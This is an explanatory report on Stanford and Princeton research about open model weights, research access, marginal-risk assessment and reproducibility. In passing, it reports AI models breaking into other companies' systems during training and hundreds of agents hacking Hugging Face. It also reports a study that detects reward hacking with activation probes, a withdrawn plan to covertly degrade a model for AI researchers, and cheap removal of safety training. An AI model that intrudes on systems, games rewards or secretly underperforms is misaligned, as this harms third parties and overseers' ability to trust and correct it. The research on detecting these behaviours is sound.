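# Open model weights, research access and reproducibility in the work of Stanford's CRFM and Princeton researchers

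## The authors, their documents and their overall position on open weights

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. Examples include the language models behind ChatGPT and image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that determine the model's output for any input. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model, look inside it and change it. Others keep the weights on their own servers, so outsiders can use the model only through an app or an API (application programming interface), which sends inputs to the developer's computers and returns the outputs.

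Whether developers should publish model weights became a policy dispute in 2023, and researchers at Stanford and Princeton wrote a series of documents about it. The Stanford group works at the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), part of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), and the Princeton group works at the Center for Information Technology Policy. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang at Stanford and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton co-wrote most of the documents.

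The CRFM and Princeton researchers favor open weights, but conditionally. They argue that published weights help science, competition and public scrutiny, and that nobody has shown much added danger for most kinds of misuse. They think governments should seek better evidence before burdening developers who publish weights. They also concede that much research needs more than weights.

- **June 2023:** a comment to the US government on AI accountability.
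- **October 2023:** the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose. New editions followed in 2024 and 2025.
- **December 2023:** a policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*.
- **February 2024:** the main paper, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The authors presented it that summer at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.
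- **March 2024:** a comment to a second government inquiry, this one about open weights, which Stanford HAI (2024) hosts. Its 21 signatories wrote in a personal capacity.
- **October 2024:** an article in *Science* on governing open models.

The project page for *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (February 2024) lists 25 authors from 16 organizations, several of which have a stake in the debate over open weights. Joelle Pineau worked at Meta, which released the Llama models. Yacine Jernite worked at Hugging Face, a company whose site distributes open models, and Peter Cihon at GitHub, which hosts open-source code. Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, and Victor Storchan from Mozilla AI. No author came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The authors state that their views are not necessarily those of their employers, and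 they thank two philanthropies and a Stanford grant program for funding. Sixteen of the 25 later signed the March comment, including Biderman and Storchan but not Pineau, Jernite or Cihon.

### What counts as an open model

Kapoor and colleagues define an open foundation model as one with widely available weights. The developer must give access to the weights but need not release anything else, such as code, training data or computing power. The developer may exclude some users, for instance by age, and may forbid certain uses. The release need not happen in stages.

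The second part matters most for questions about science. Under this definition, Llama 2 and Pythia are both open models, although a scientist can do far more with Pythia. Meta released Llama 2 without its training data. EleutherAI released Pythia for researchers, together with its data and with checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training.

The authors call the split "reductive, but useful" and chose it with risk in mind. Once a developer publishes weights, it permanently loses exclusive control over what people do with the model. This makes the split sensible for a debate about misuse, but less obviously so for one about reproducible research, which depends on whether a second team can obtain everything the first team used.

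From the definition Kapoor and colleagues derive five properties that set open models apart from closed ones.

*Broader access* comes first. A developer can try to limit who gets the weights, but Meta's first LLaMA release in March 2023 showed that such limits are hard to enforce. Many people still lack the money or expertise to use the weights.

*Greater customizability* comes from having the model's weights. Users can fine-tune the model (train it further on new data), prune it (remove parts) or quantize it (store its weights less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware). Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5 in January 2024, but they set the terms. Users who have the weights can also remove safety training, which cost less than $200 in one experiment on a Llama 2 chat model.

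*Local use* means a hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential records to the developer.

*No way to rescind access* means that a developer can stop further downloads but cannot recall existing copies, which users can share over peer-to-peer networks.

The last property is *weak monitoring*. A developer does not see what people do with its model on their own computers or on rented cloud machines, though it might arrange some oversight with companies that specialize in hosting models.

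The authors then name five benefits: more people decide what counts as acceptable model behavior, innovation increases, science accelerates, transparency improves, and the market becomes less concentrated and less dependent on a few identical models. This report focuses on science and transparency. The authors attribute the scientific benefit to broader access and customizability, but the fourth property, that a release can't be reversed, also contributes. Closed developers regularly retire models that researchers have used in published work. Nobody can retire a downloaded copy, so researchers can still use it to check old results, although the same irreversibility makes open release risky.

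### Marginal risk

To judge the risks of open models, the authors ask about *marginal* risk, which is the risk an open model adds beyond what closed models and existing technology, such as web search, already create. A biosecurity example shows why they insist on this comparison. In October 2023, researchers from MIT reported that open language models could help a user find information on pandemic-causing pathogens, and they recommended against letting such weights spread, but they had not compared the models with the internet. In a blog post also titled *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point to later studies by the research organization RAND and by OpenAI that made the comparison. Neither study found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with the internet alone.

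The framework for assessing marginal risk borrows from threat modeling in computer security. An analyst works through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defenses already exist.
4. Gather evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
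6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The exception was a 2023 study of child sexual abuse material by David Thiel and colleagues. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot establish on its own that open models increase the risk. The signatories of the March comment put this slightly more strongly, writing that the six studies do not offer "persuasive evidence" of marginal risk.

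They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk considerable for non-consensual intimate imagery. People had faked such images with Photoshop for years, but an open image model lets a non-expert make them of a specific person on a laptop or phone, and users can easily get around any built-in guardrails. They saw no feasible way to stop the spread of models already in circulation, and had more hope for action against models tailored to this use and against distribution of the images.

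They judged the marginal risk low for automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security holes in other software. Attackers already had free tools for this, the authors knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same models to find and patch the holes first.

The low rating for marginal risk dates from early 2024 and has held up poorly. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems during training, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), an August report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. These models are closed, so the incidents do not measure the risk that open weights add, but they do weaken the assumptions behind the rating. In their sixth step, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically as models improved,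 and that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Open models tend to reach the level of closed ones after a delay, and the developer of an open model can neither watch for intrusions nor withdraw the model after one. The assessment would have to be redone with current models. The result need not be alarming, since defenders have the new models too, but the 2024 rating can no longer be relied on. The authors themselves warned in the blog post that minimal marginal risk today does not prove that risks will not arise later.

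The authors admit that the framework has a larger gap. It gives no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk, and it leaves out the downsides of not releasing. If an analyst completed all six steps for a new model and found a moderate added risk of fraud, the framework would not help them decide whether the interpretability studies or replications that the model makes possible justify that risk. It also doesn't cover risks that nobody has thought of yet, and the authors explicitly set aside scenarios in which AI systems escape human control.

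The paper requires a claim of risk to pass six steps but sets no comparable test for a claim of benefit. The authors call the economic benefits largely undocumented and ask competition regulators to measure them. For the scientific benefits, they can point to published research that used open weights.

### The NTIA inquiry

The March 2024 comment responded to an inquiry that began with President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public and then report to the president on powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the Commerce Department, carried out the inquiry. In its notice in the Federal Register (2024), published on February 26, NTIA asked the public more than 50 questions, including how open models can "enable or enhance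 scientific research" and how the benefits change when the training data or source code is also available. NTIA cited the December 2023 policy brief in the notice. The February paper is dated February 27, the day after the notice was published.

In a comment to NTIA hosted by Stanford HAI, the signatories asked the agency to put marginal risk at the center of its report. They said federal agencies should conduct marginal risk assessments, fund research on them and use them in procurement, and that requirements on developers should wait for substantial empirical evidence. Where harm was already clear, as with intimate imagery and child abuse material, they thought the best places to intervene might be downstream of the weights. They suggested that the government consider disclosure requirements, but warned against making developers liable for what others do with a model, because open developers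 have little control over that. They claimed that weights are essential for several kinds of interpretability, security and safety research, and that broad access supports reproducibility. They added that some safety research also needs training data and checkpoints.

NTIA received 332 comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. It concluded that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time", because there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against set thresholds and keep the option of restrictions open.

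The Stanford and Princeton work clearly influenced NTIA, which organized its analysis around marginal risk and cited the paper when discussing hacking tools, market entry, research that safety filters would block, and the need for training data. NTIA justified the marginal approach by saying that commenters generally agreed on it. That agreement is a little less broad than it looks, because NTIA's list of commenters in favor includes Meta, GitHub and the Center for Democracy and Technology (a nonprofit), all of which had staff who co-wrote the paper. The list also contains two passages that match the first and second paragraphs of the March comment, and NTIA credits the second to a different group.

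NTIA modified the paper's framework. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology, including smaller AI models, and posed by future releases beyond the risk from open models already in circulation. The third condition is NTIA's own addition, and it follows from irreversibility, since a restriction can do little about weights that people already have. It also exposes a difficulty in requiring evidence first, because, as NTIA observed, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a developer had released the dangerous model. NTIA's remedy was to watch the leading closed models as an early sign of what open ones would soon be able to do.

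The executive order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, a model's weights). As NTIA acknowledged, the models that people use to make abusive images are far smaller. The inquiry therefore largely excluded the harm for which the authors had the strongest evidence.

NTIA agreed that open weights let universities and nonprofits contribute more to research and make it easier for independent teams to reproduce and validate results. It thought the net benefit might be limited where researchers lack computing power or training data. It also noted several commenters' suggestion that developers could instead give selected researchers protected access to a model without publishing the weights, an arrangement known as structured access. NTIA recommended that the government also help independent researchers gain access to certain closed models.

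### US policy since the report

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed open models and called them essential for academic research because such research often depends on a model's weights and training data. This is close to the position of Kapoor and colleagues, who also make the point about data.

The 2026 measures deal with security. In June Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. On August 4 the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for the testing. Xinhua, citing people who had spoken to American media, reported that the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and that companies submit them voluntarily. It also reported that American open-weight models are exempt, at least until one of them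 makes a leap in capability. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The signatories of 2024 had feared that regulation would burden open developers more than closed ones, but this framework would burden closed developers more.

The White House has not released the text, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders cannot tell whether research played any part in that decision. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed the range of models the framework covers among the unknowns. The exemption also does not amount to active support. In August, Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House had left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national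 security. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing benefits that included lower AI costs for companies across many industries, according to Dille (2026) in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

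## Research access: what outsiders can study with the weights

The scientific case for open weights is short. Kapoor and colleagues give it two paragraphs in their paper, under the heading "Accelerating science", and the signatories of the comment hosted by Stanford HAI give it one. Both texts call weights "essential" for several forms of research on security, safety and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally). Neither sets the argument out in steps, but it appears to run like this:

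1. Some research needs access to a model's internals, or the freedom to modify the model.
2. Developers of closed models do not normally give outsiders either.
3. So open weights make possible research that nobody outside the companies would otherwise do.

The signatories add that much of this research concerns risk, so a government that restricted weights to reduce risk would also lose some of the work that reduces it.

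How much of this holds depends on how strictly one reads "needs" and "normally".

### What an API leaves out

An API returns only a model's output, sometimes with the probabilities of the likeliest next words. Having the weights adds a good deal.

Access to the weights lets researchers see the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes at each layer between input and output. They can record these numbers, or overwrite some of them mid-computation and see what changes. They can also compute *gradients*, which measure how much the output would shift if a weight or a piece of the input changed slightly. Developers use gradients to train models, and researchers use them to search automatically for inputs that produce a particular output.

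Researchers who have the weights can also fine-tune a model on any data by any method, whereas a closed developer can restrict the content of the data or the amount of training. The model has no input or output filters unless the researchers add them.

Researchers who use a model through an API may not know what they are studying. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, quote a team that left OpenAI's InstructGPT out of a comparison with GPT-3 because it could not tell whether the two models differed only in their instruction training, or even whether they shared a base model.

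### The eleven studies

As evidence, Kapoor and colleagues list 11 studies that used open models such as GPT-2, Llama 2 and Pythia. They describe each study in one line without recording what access it needed, but this is fairly clear from the methods.

| What the study did | Access it needed |
|---|---|
| Explained a model's behavior by its internal components | Activations, and the ability to alter them |
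| Compared a model's internal representations with measurements of brain activity | Activations |
| Developed attacks on open models that also work on closed ones | Gradients |
| Tested ways to stop attackers extracting sensitive information | The ability to change the weights |
| Made fine-tuning cheaper by compressing the model | The weights |
| Undid safety training with a little fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |
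| Trained models for medical use | Fine-tuning |
| Watermarked a model's text | Control over how the model picks each word |
| Assessed whether outsiders can verify what a model was trained on | Training data and checkpoints |
| Analyzed how a model changes during training | Checkpoints |
| Measured how "quality" filters on training data affect toxicity and performance | Training data, and new training runs |

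The three studies at the bottom needed more than weights. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this and cite them as research that data and checkpoints made possible. The study of data filters barely belongs on the list, because researchers have to train models with and without a filter to learn what it does.

Three other studies could in principle have been done with less access. The paper cites work showing that fine-tuning can weaken the safety training of closed models too. Medical researchers could use a closed developer's fine-tuning service if they were willing to send the developer their data. Watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in text to mark it as machine-made, requires control over word choice, which an API could offer. The remaining five of the 11 studies needed access to the model's internals.

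The list also can't show that any of these studies required open weights, since researchers tend to use whatever is available. The authors call the list non-comprehensive, and it rests on data compiled by Biderman, whose organization, EleutherAI, built three of the eight models involved.

### How GPT-2 picks a name

One study on the list does show what access to a model's internals makes possible. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues asked which parts of GPT-2 small lead it to correctly favor "Mary" when completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

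GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. The team measured how much higher the model scored "Mary" than "John". They then ran the model on a version of the sentence with different names, saved the activations, and inserted those of a single head into the original run. If the gap between the scores changed, that head affected the prediction. Working backward from the output in this way, they found 26 heads that together carry out a simple procedure. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this signal to steer later heads away from "John", and the last group copies the remaining name to the output.

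To check the explanation, the team replaced the activations of everything outside this circuit with averages. The circuit alone kept 87% of the original preference. When the team disabled the heads that copy the name, other heads copied it instead, which would have been hard to guess from the model's answers.

Each step required reading and overwriting activations, so some research does need access to a model's internals. It is less clear that this work needed published weights, since GPT-2 small has only 124 million parameters and a university could train a model of that size itself. OpenAI's release of the weights in 2019 saved such a team money and gave every team the same model to study.

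That reservation doesn't apply to large models, because no university can build its own substitute for a leading model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed.

A more recent study examined where a model learned its behavior as well as how it behaves. In September 2026 Ai2, the nonprofit behind the Olmo models, described work by Goodfire, an interpretability company, on preference training, in which developers show a model better and worse answers so that it learns to favor the better kind. Goodfire predicted how this training would change a model's behavior, traced unwanted behavior to individual training examples, and tested targeted fixes that preserved the broader gains in capability. Ai2 has an interest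 in publicizing the work because it promotes Ai2's own models, but the research did depend on access to the training data. With the weights alone, Goodfire could have found the unwanted behavior but not the examples that caused it.

### Filters

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the safety measures on closed models complicate some research and prevent some entirely. Their example is *Social Simulacra*, a 2022 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues that used a language model to simulate how people might behave in an online community, including by posting toxic comments. A designer who wants to know what trolls will do needs the simulation to include such comments, but Kapoor and colleagues write that most closed models would suppress them.

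The example supports the point about filters better than the point about weights. Park and colleagues used GPT-3, a closed model that OpenAI offered through its API. They needed an unfiltered model, which a developer can supply without publishing the weights. But the developer can later stop offering it, and then the next team can't do the same work.

Researchers can at least report a filter they can see. In 2026 Anthropic planned to make its model Claude Fable 5 perform worse, in ways users could not see, when they used it for frontier AI development. It then changed course, according to the news report *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Under such a policy, a researcher who got a poor result could not have told whether the model was weak at the task or the developer had weakened it. A researcher who runs downloaded weights can rule out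 any weakening by the developer after the release.

### Structured access

Seger and colleagues accept that outside researchers often have too little access, but they argue that developers can fix this without publishing weights. They expect some future models to be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, so they look for other ways to get the same benefits.

Seger and colleagues say the access researchers need depends on the type of research. Evaluation and benchmark research can often use an ordinary API, because it compares a model's outputs with its prompts. Alignment research, which tries to make models reflect human preferences and values, typically requires fine-tuning, which a flexible enough API can also offer. Only interpretability research needs full or nearly full access. Seger and colleagues thought this need mattered little for the largest models, because in 2023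 interpretability techniques were not yet practical at that size.

Two proposed arrangements would serve researchers who need more than the public API. With a *research API*, the model would stay on the developer's servers, but approved researchers would get wider permissions. With a *gated download*, vetted groups would receive the weights and run them on their own hardware. The developer would check recipients' identities, keep records and, where feasible, put a unique fingerprint in each copy. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, when it gave partner institutions early access to study bias and ways to detect machine-written text.

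This weakens the argument that developers should publish the weights because outsiders need access to a model's internals. Wang's team could have done the same work with a gated download. But gating fails if the weights leak, as Meta's LLaMA did soon after Meta gave it to approved researchers.

The more serious difficulty, as Seger and colleagues point out, is that the developer decides who gets access. A company with more requests than it can handle may favor people it knows, or people whose work suits its commercial interests. Even an honest and competent outsider may have only "independence by permissions," meaning that the research is sound but the developer controls which questions it can address. With the newest models, researchers may not know what access to ask for, and the developer has little reason to tell them. Seger and colleagues suggest that a body representing several groups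 of stakeholders should allocate access instead. Published weights avoid the problem because nobody has to approve the researcher or the question.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, two leading closed developers went further than a research API and let outside evaluators in. This followed a series of incidents, including one in July in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for the change. Outsiders had often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, but the July incident arose much earlier in development.

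Anthropic moved first, giving "employee-like access" in October to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it chose this over publication because some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

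METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much redaction can matter. Anthropic had broader rights over this report and could redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR was allowed to disclose this, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but have to take METR's word for what it showed.

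OpenAI's arrangements are tighter. In September the company published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November it announced Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff can examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw reasoning and records of past training runs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. It takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI declined, and will give an unredacted report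 to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce acknowledges that this is not "employee-level" access, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months and allowed to explain its conditions and limitations publicly. Critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) were unimpressed by the program as a whole. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more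 people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

These programs weaken the premise that closed developers give outsiders only an API, but they do little for the ordinary researcher. They exist to assess the risks of particular companies, and each admits a small team that the company has agreed to. They would not help a doctoral student who wants to compare a model's activations with brain scans. Open weights would not replace the evaluators either, because evaluators can examine unreleased models and the company's own evaluations, neither of which is included with downloaded weights. Transluce itself says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency, and it supports wider access for other researchers.

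### Whether findings on open models carry over

Much of the value of research on open models depends on whether its results also hold for closed models, which are more capable on average and have many users.

Some findings from open models also apply to closed ones. In the attack study that Kapoor and colleagues list, researchers developed attacks on open models that then worked on closed models. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers can use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed models that are harder to find by running the closed models alone. If flaws transfer, research on open models helps both people who want to protect closed models and people who want to attack them.

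The study of GPT-2 small does not establish that a model thousands of times larger picks names with the same kind of circuit. The method transfers more readily than the detailed account of the model's internals. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating at the task. The researchers built probes, small detectors that read a model's activations, to catch reward hacking in real time and at scale. Interpretability has evidently become more practical since Seger and colleagues judged it too immature for the largest models, which makes access to large models more valuable than they allowed. Using such a probe on a closed model still requires the developer's cooperation.

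Size is a further obstacle. Seger and colleagues note that some abilities appear reliably only in the largest models, and that smaller ones lack them even after training on a larger model's outputs. This objection has weakened since 2023. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. Researchers with open weights can therefore study models close to last year's frontier, which is good enough for many questions, but not for studying a danger that first appears in the newest model.

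Researchers also need enough computing power to run a model, and Seger and colleagues say that outside safety researchers sometimes lack it for highly capable models. Their own figures suggest that running at least one large model was inexpensive. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fitted on two rented processors that cost about $2 an hour each. But many of the experiments that weights permit involve training, and retraining a model repeatedly costs much more than running it for an afternoon.

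Bengio and colleagues cautiously agree with Kapoor and colleagues about the general research benefits of open weights. They write that open weights let people with fewer resources study and build on existing models, and that having more researchers makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find harmful flaws. They see additional benefits when developers also share training data, code, evaluation tools and documentation. The agreement is not fully independent, because Bommasani and Kapoor belonged to the writing group. Elizabeth Seger, the lead author of the case for structured access, was also a member.

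## Reproducibility: four senses and what each requires

The Stanford and Princeton researchers use the word "reproducibility" in several senses. Kapoor and colleagues write that closed developers undermine reproducibility when they retire models, because nobody can then rerun the same study. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, call an evaluation reproducible if the developer has released the code and prompts for it. They ask separately whether outsiders could reassemble the training data. Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether evaluation scores are valid.

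These uses amount to four tasks with different requirements. The researchers do not draw this division themselves. It is an interpretation of their texts.

| Task | What it requires | Are published weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun a study later on the same model | Lasting access to a fixed model | Yes, if the study reports its own prompts and settings |
| Repeat a developer's evaluation | The developer's code, prompts and settings | No |
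| Check that an evaluation is valid | Knowledge of the training data | No |
| Rebuild the model | Training data, code and computing power | No |

### Rerunning a study: the Codex case

The researchers' evidence on reproducibility comes mainly from one event. The February 2024 paper and the comment hosted by Stanford HAI both cite it through Kapoor and Narayanan's March 2023 post on the AI Snake Oil blog, *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*.

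Codex was an OpenAI model for writing code, and researchers could reach it only through OpenAI. On a Monday in March 2023, the company announced that it would end support that Thursday. Kapoor and Narayanan searched computer science preprints written since August 2021 and found 96 with "Codex" in the abstract. They call this a likely undercount because it leaves out papers published elsewhere and papers still in draft, but the search also picks up papers that mention Codex without having used it. Their post gives the number of papers as about a hundred in one place and "hundreds" in another, and the count supports only the lower figure.

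After criticism, OpenAI said researchers could apply to keep using Codex. The company would decide who qualified, and access would last only "for a limited period of time". It advised everyone else to move to GPT-3.5, which Kapoor and Narayanan considered worse than Codex in some settings. OpenAI offered fixed versions of its newer models, called snapshots, but kept each for only three months.

A substitute model does not solve the problem, even if it is better. If a researcher reruns a study on a newer model and gets a different result, the original paper may have been wrong or the two models may differ, and there is no way to tell which. Kapoor and Narayanan recommended open models such as BLOOM, which help with future studies but could not have made the existing papers reproducible, because their results were about Codex.

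### How quickly closed models disappear

Codex could have been an unusually careless retirement. More recent evidence suggests that the notice has improved but the underlying problem remains.

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched about 61,000 biomedical abstracts from 2022 to early 2026 for language model names. They matched the 50 most common models to their retirement dates, which left 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. Closed commercial models with a known version made up 78% of the mentions and open-weight models 12%. In 42% of all mentions, the developer had already retired the model when the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. Of 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a third came out after Anthropic withdrew it.

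The 42% is probably too low. Wolfrath and colleagues treated GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which account for about 16% of the mentions, as having no retirement date, but OpenAI has since set one. They also excluded papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", which nobody could rerun with confidence. They did not try to repeat any of the studies, so the figure measures only how many papers lose their model. Some of those papers' findings might still hold on another model.

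Providers can also withdraw models much faster than this. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports an audit of its own experiments, which used 15 models from one provider in late May and early June. By August 17 the provider had withdrawn ten of them. The raw outputs survived, so other researchers could still check the analysis, but they could not regenerate the outputs.

OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months' notice for specialized variants, but it may give as little as two weeks for previews. In October 2026 it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o, which will shut down on January 14, 2027. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. OpenAI is also ending self-serve fine-tuning. From January 6, 2027, even active customers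 cannot start new jobs, so nobody will be able to repeat a study that trained an OpenAI model this way.

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic says it gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model and acknowledges that researchers lose access for "ongoing and comparative studies". Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose version label dates from September 2025, was no longer available by the end of November 2026. Anthropic also no longer lets users change the temperature on its newer models, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. Researchers often set it to zero to make results easier to repeat, as Wolfrath and colleagues did when they used GPT-4o to extract model names.

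Longer notice gives a business time to switch models. It does little for a researcher who reads the paper three years later.

Some research results, such as a correct proof, remain valid after the model that produced them is no longer available. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) accept the use of closed models to show that some model can do a thing at all, and to generate candidate solutions that people can check independently. Problems arise when a paper makes a claim about how a model behaves that is meant to hold the next time someone runs it.

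### Closed models that their developers keep

Researchers could rerun a study on a closed model if its developer froze the model and let them use it indefinitely. The European Open Source AI Index therefore goes too far in concluding from the Codex case that reproducible research needs "strictly open-source" models.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It listed restricted research among the downsides of retiring models. But outsiders can't use a stored model until someone runs it for them, and Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in line with the number it serves.

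In one notable exception so far, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its app and, on request, through the API. The company says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it intends to grant API access liberally. It chose Opus 3 partly because the model was interesting to study and partly because many users loved its character. It has not promised the same for other models.

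A researcher who used Opus 3 can probably rerun the work today. Whether that will still be possible in five years depends on Anthropic. Michaelov and colleagues say the developer of a closed model would have to let users specify an exact version, commit to keeping it available, and assure them that it has not changed. They knew of no developer that did all of this.

Publishing a model's weights at retirement would give researchers what they need to rerun old studies. Some users of GPT-4o are asking OpenAI to do this, mostly because they miss the model's company. According to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a campaigner proposed in October that OpenAI release the weights as an archive, without the training data, training process or internal tools. He compared this to asking for the finished dish without the recipe. The release would not let anyone find out how OpenAI made GPT-4o.

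### The same weights, different answers

Michaelov and colleagues warn that although published weights make a stable version of a model possible, results also depend on the hardware, the software and any quantization of the weights. They advise researchers to report these details, note where and when they downloaded the model, and keep a copy if they can.

This matters most to researchers who don't run the weights themselves. Many rent access from a hosting company, which may compress the model or configure it differently. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin statistically compared samples of text from commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with samples from the weights Meta had published. Of 31 services, 11 produced measurably different text. A researcher who rents Llama from a host and writes "we used Llama" may not have used quite the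 model that others can download. This is a weak point in the case for open weights, which Liang also helped make as a co-author of the February 2024 paper.

Even an uncompressed model can give different answers to the same prompt with the temperature at zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the total. A graphics processor may change that order depending on how many requests it handles at once. This usually has no visible effect, but when two candidate words have almost equal scores, it can change which one the model picks, and all the text after that word may differ.

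In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that the order of operations no longer depended on the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

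The variation can affect scores as well as wording. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Jiayi Yuan and colleagues changed the type and number of processors and the number of questions handled at once. The accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9%, more than many of the improvements that papers report.

Open weights are still an advantage. He's team could fix the problem because it controlled both the weights and the software. A user of a closed API controls neither, and usually doesn't know what hardware or compression the developer uses. Even with open weights, though, someone who wants to repeat a study needs a record of the whole setup, and should run the test several times before concluding that a small difference means anything.

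### Repeating a developer's evaluation

When a company announces that its model scored 85% on a test, an outsider with the weights can give the model the same test. If the outsider gets 78%, they cannot tell why from the weights alone. The company may have worded the questions differently, shown the model worked examples, allowed several attempts or marked the answers more generously.

For this reason, Wan and colleagues count an evaluation as externally reproducible only if the company publishes both the code and the prompts. Earlier editions of the index left the standard vague. Few companies meet this requirement, and publishing weights alone does not satisfy it.

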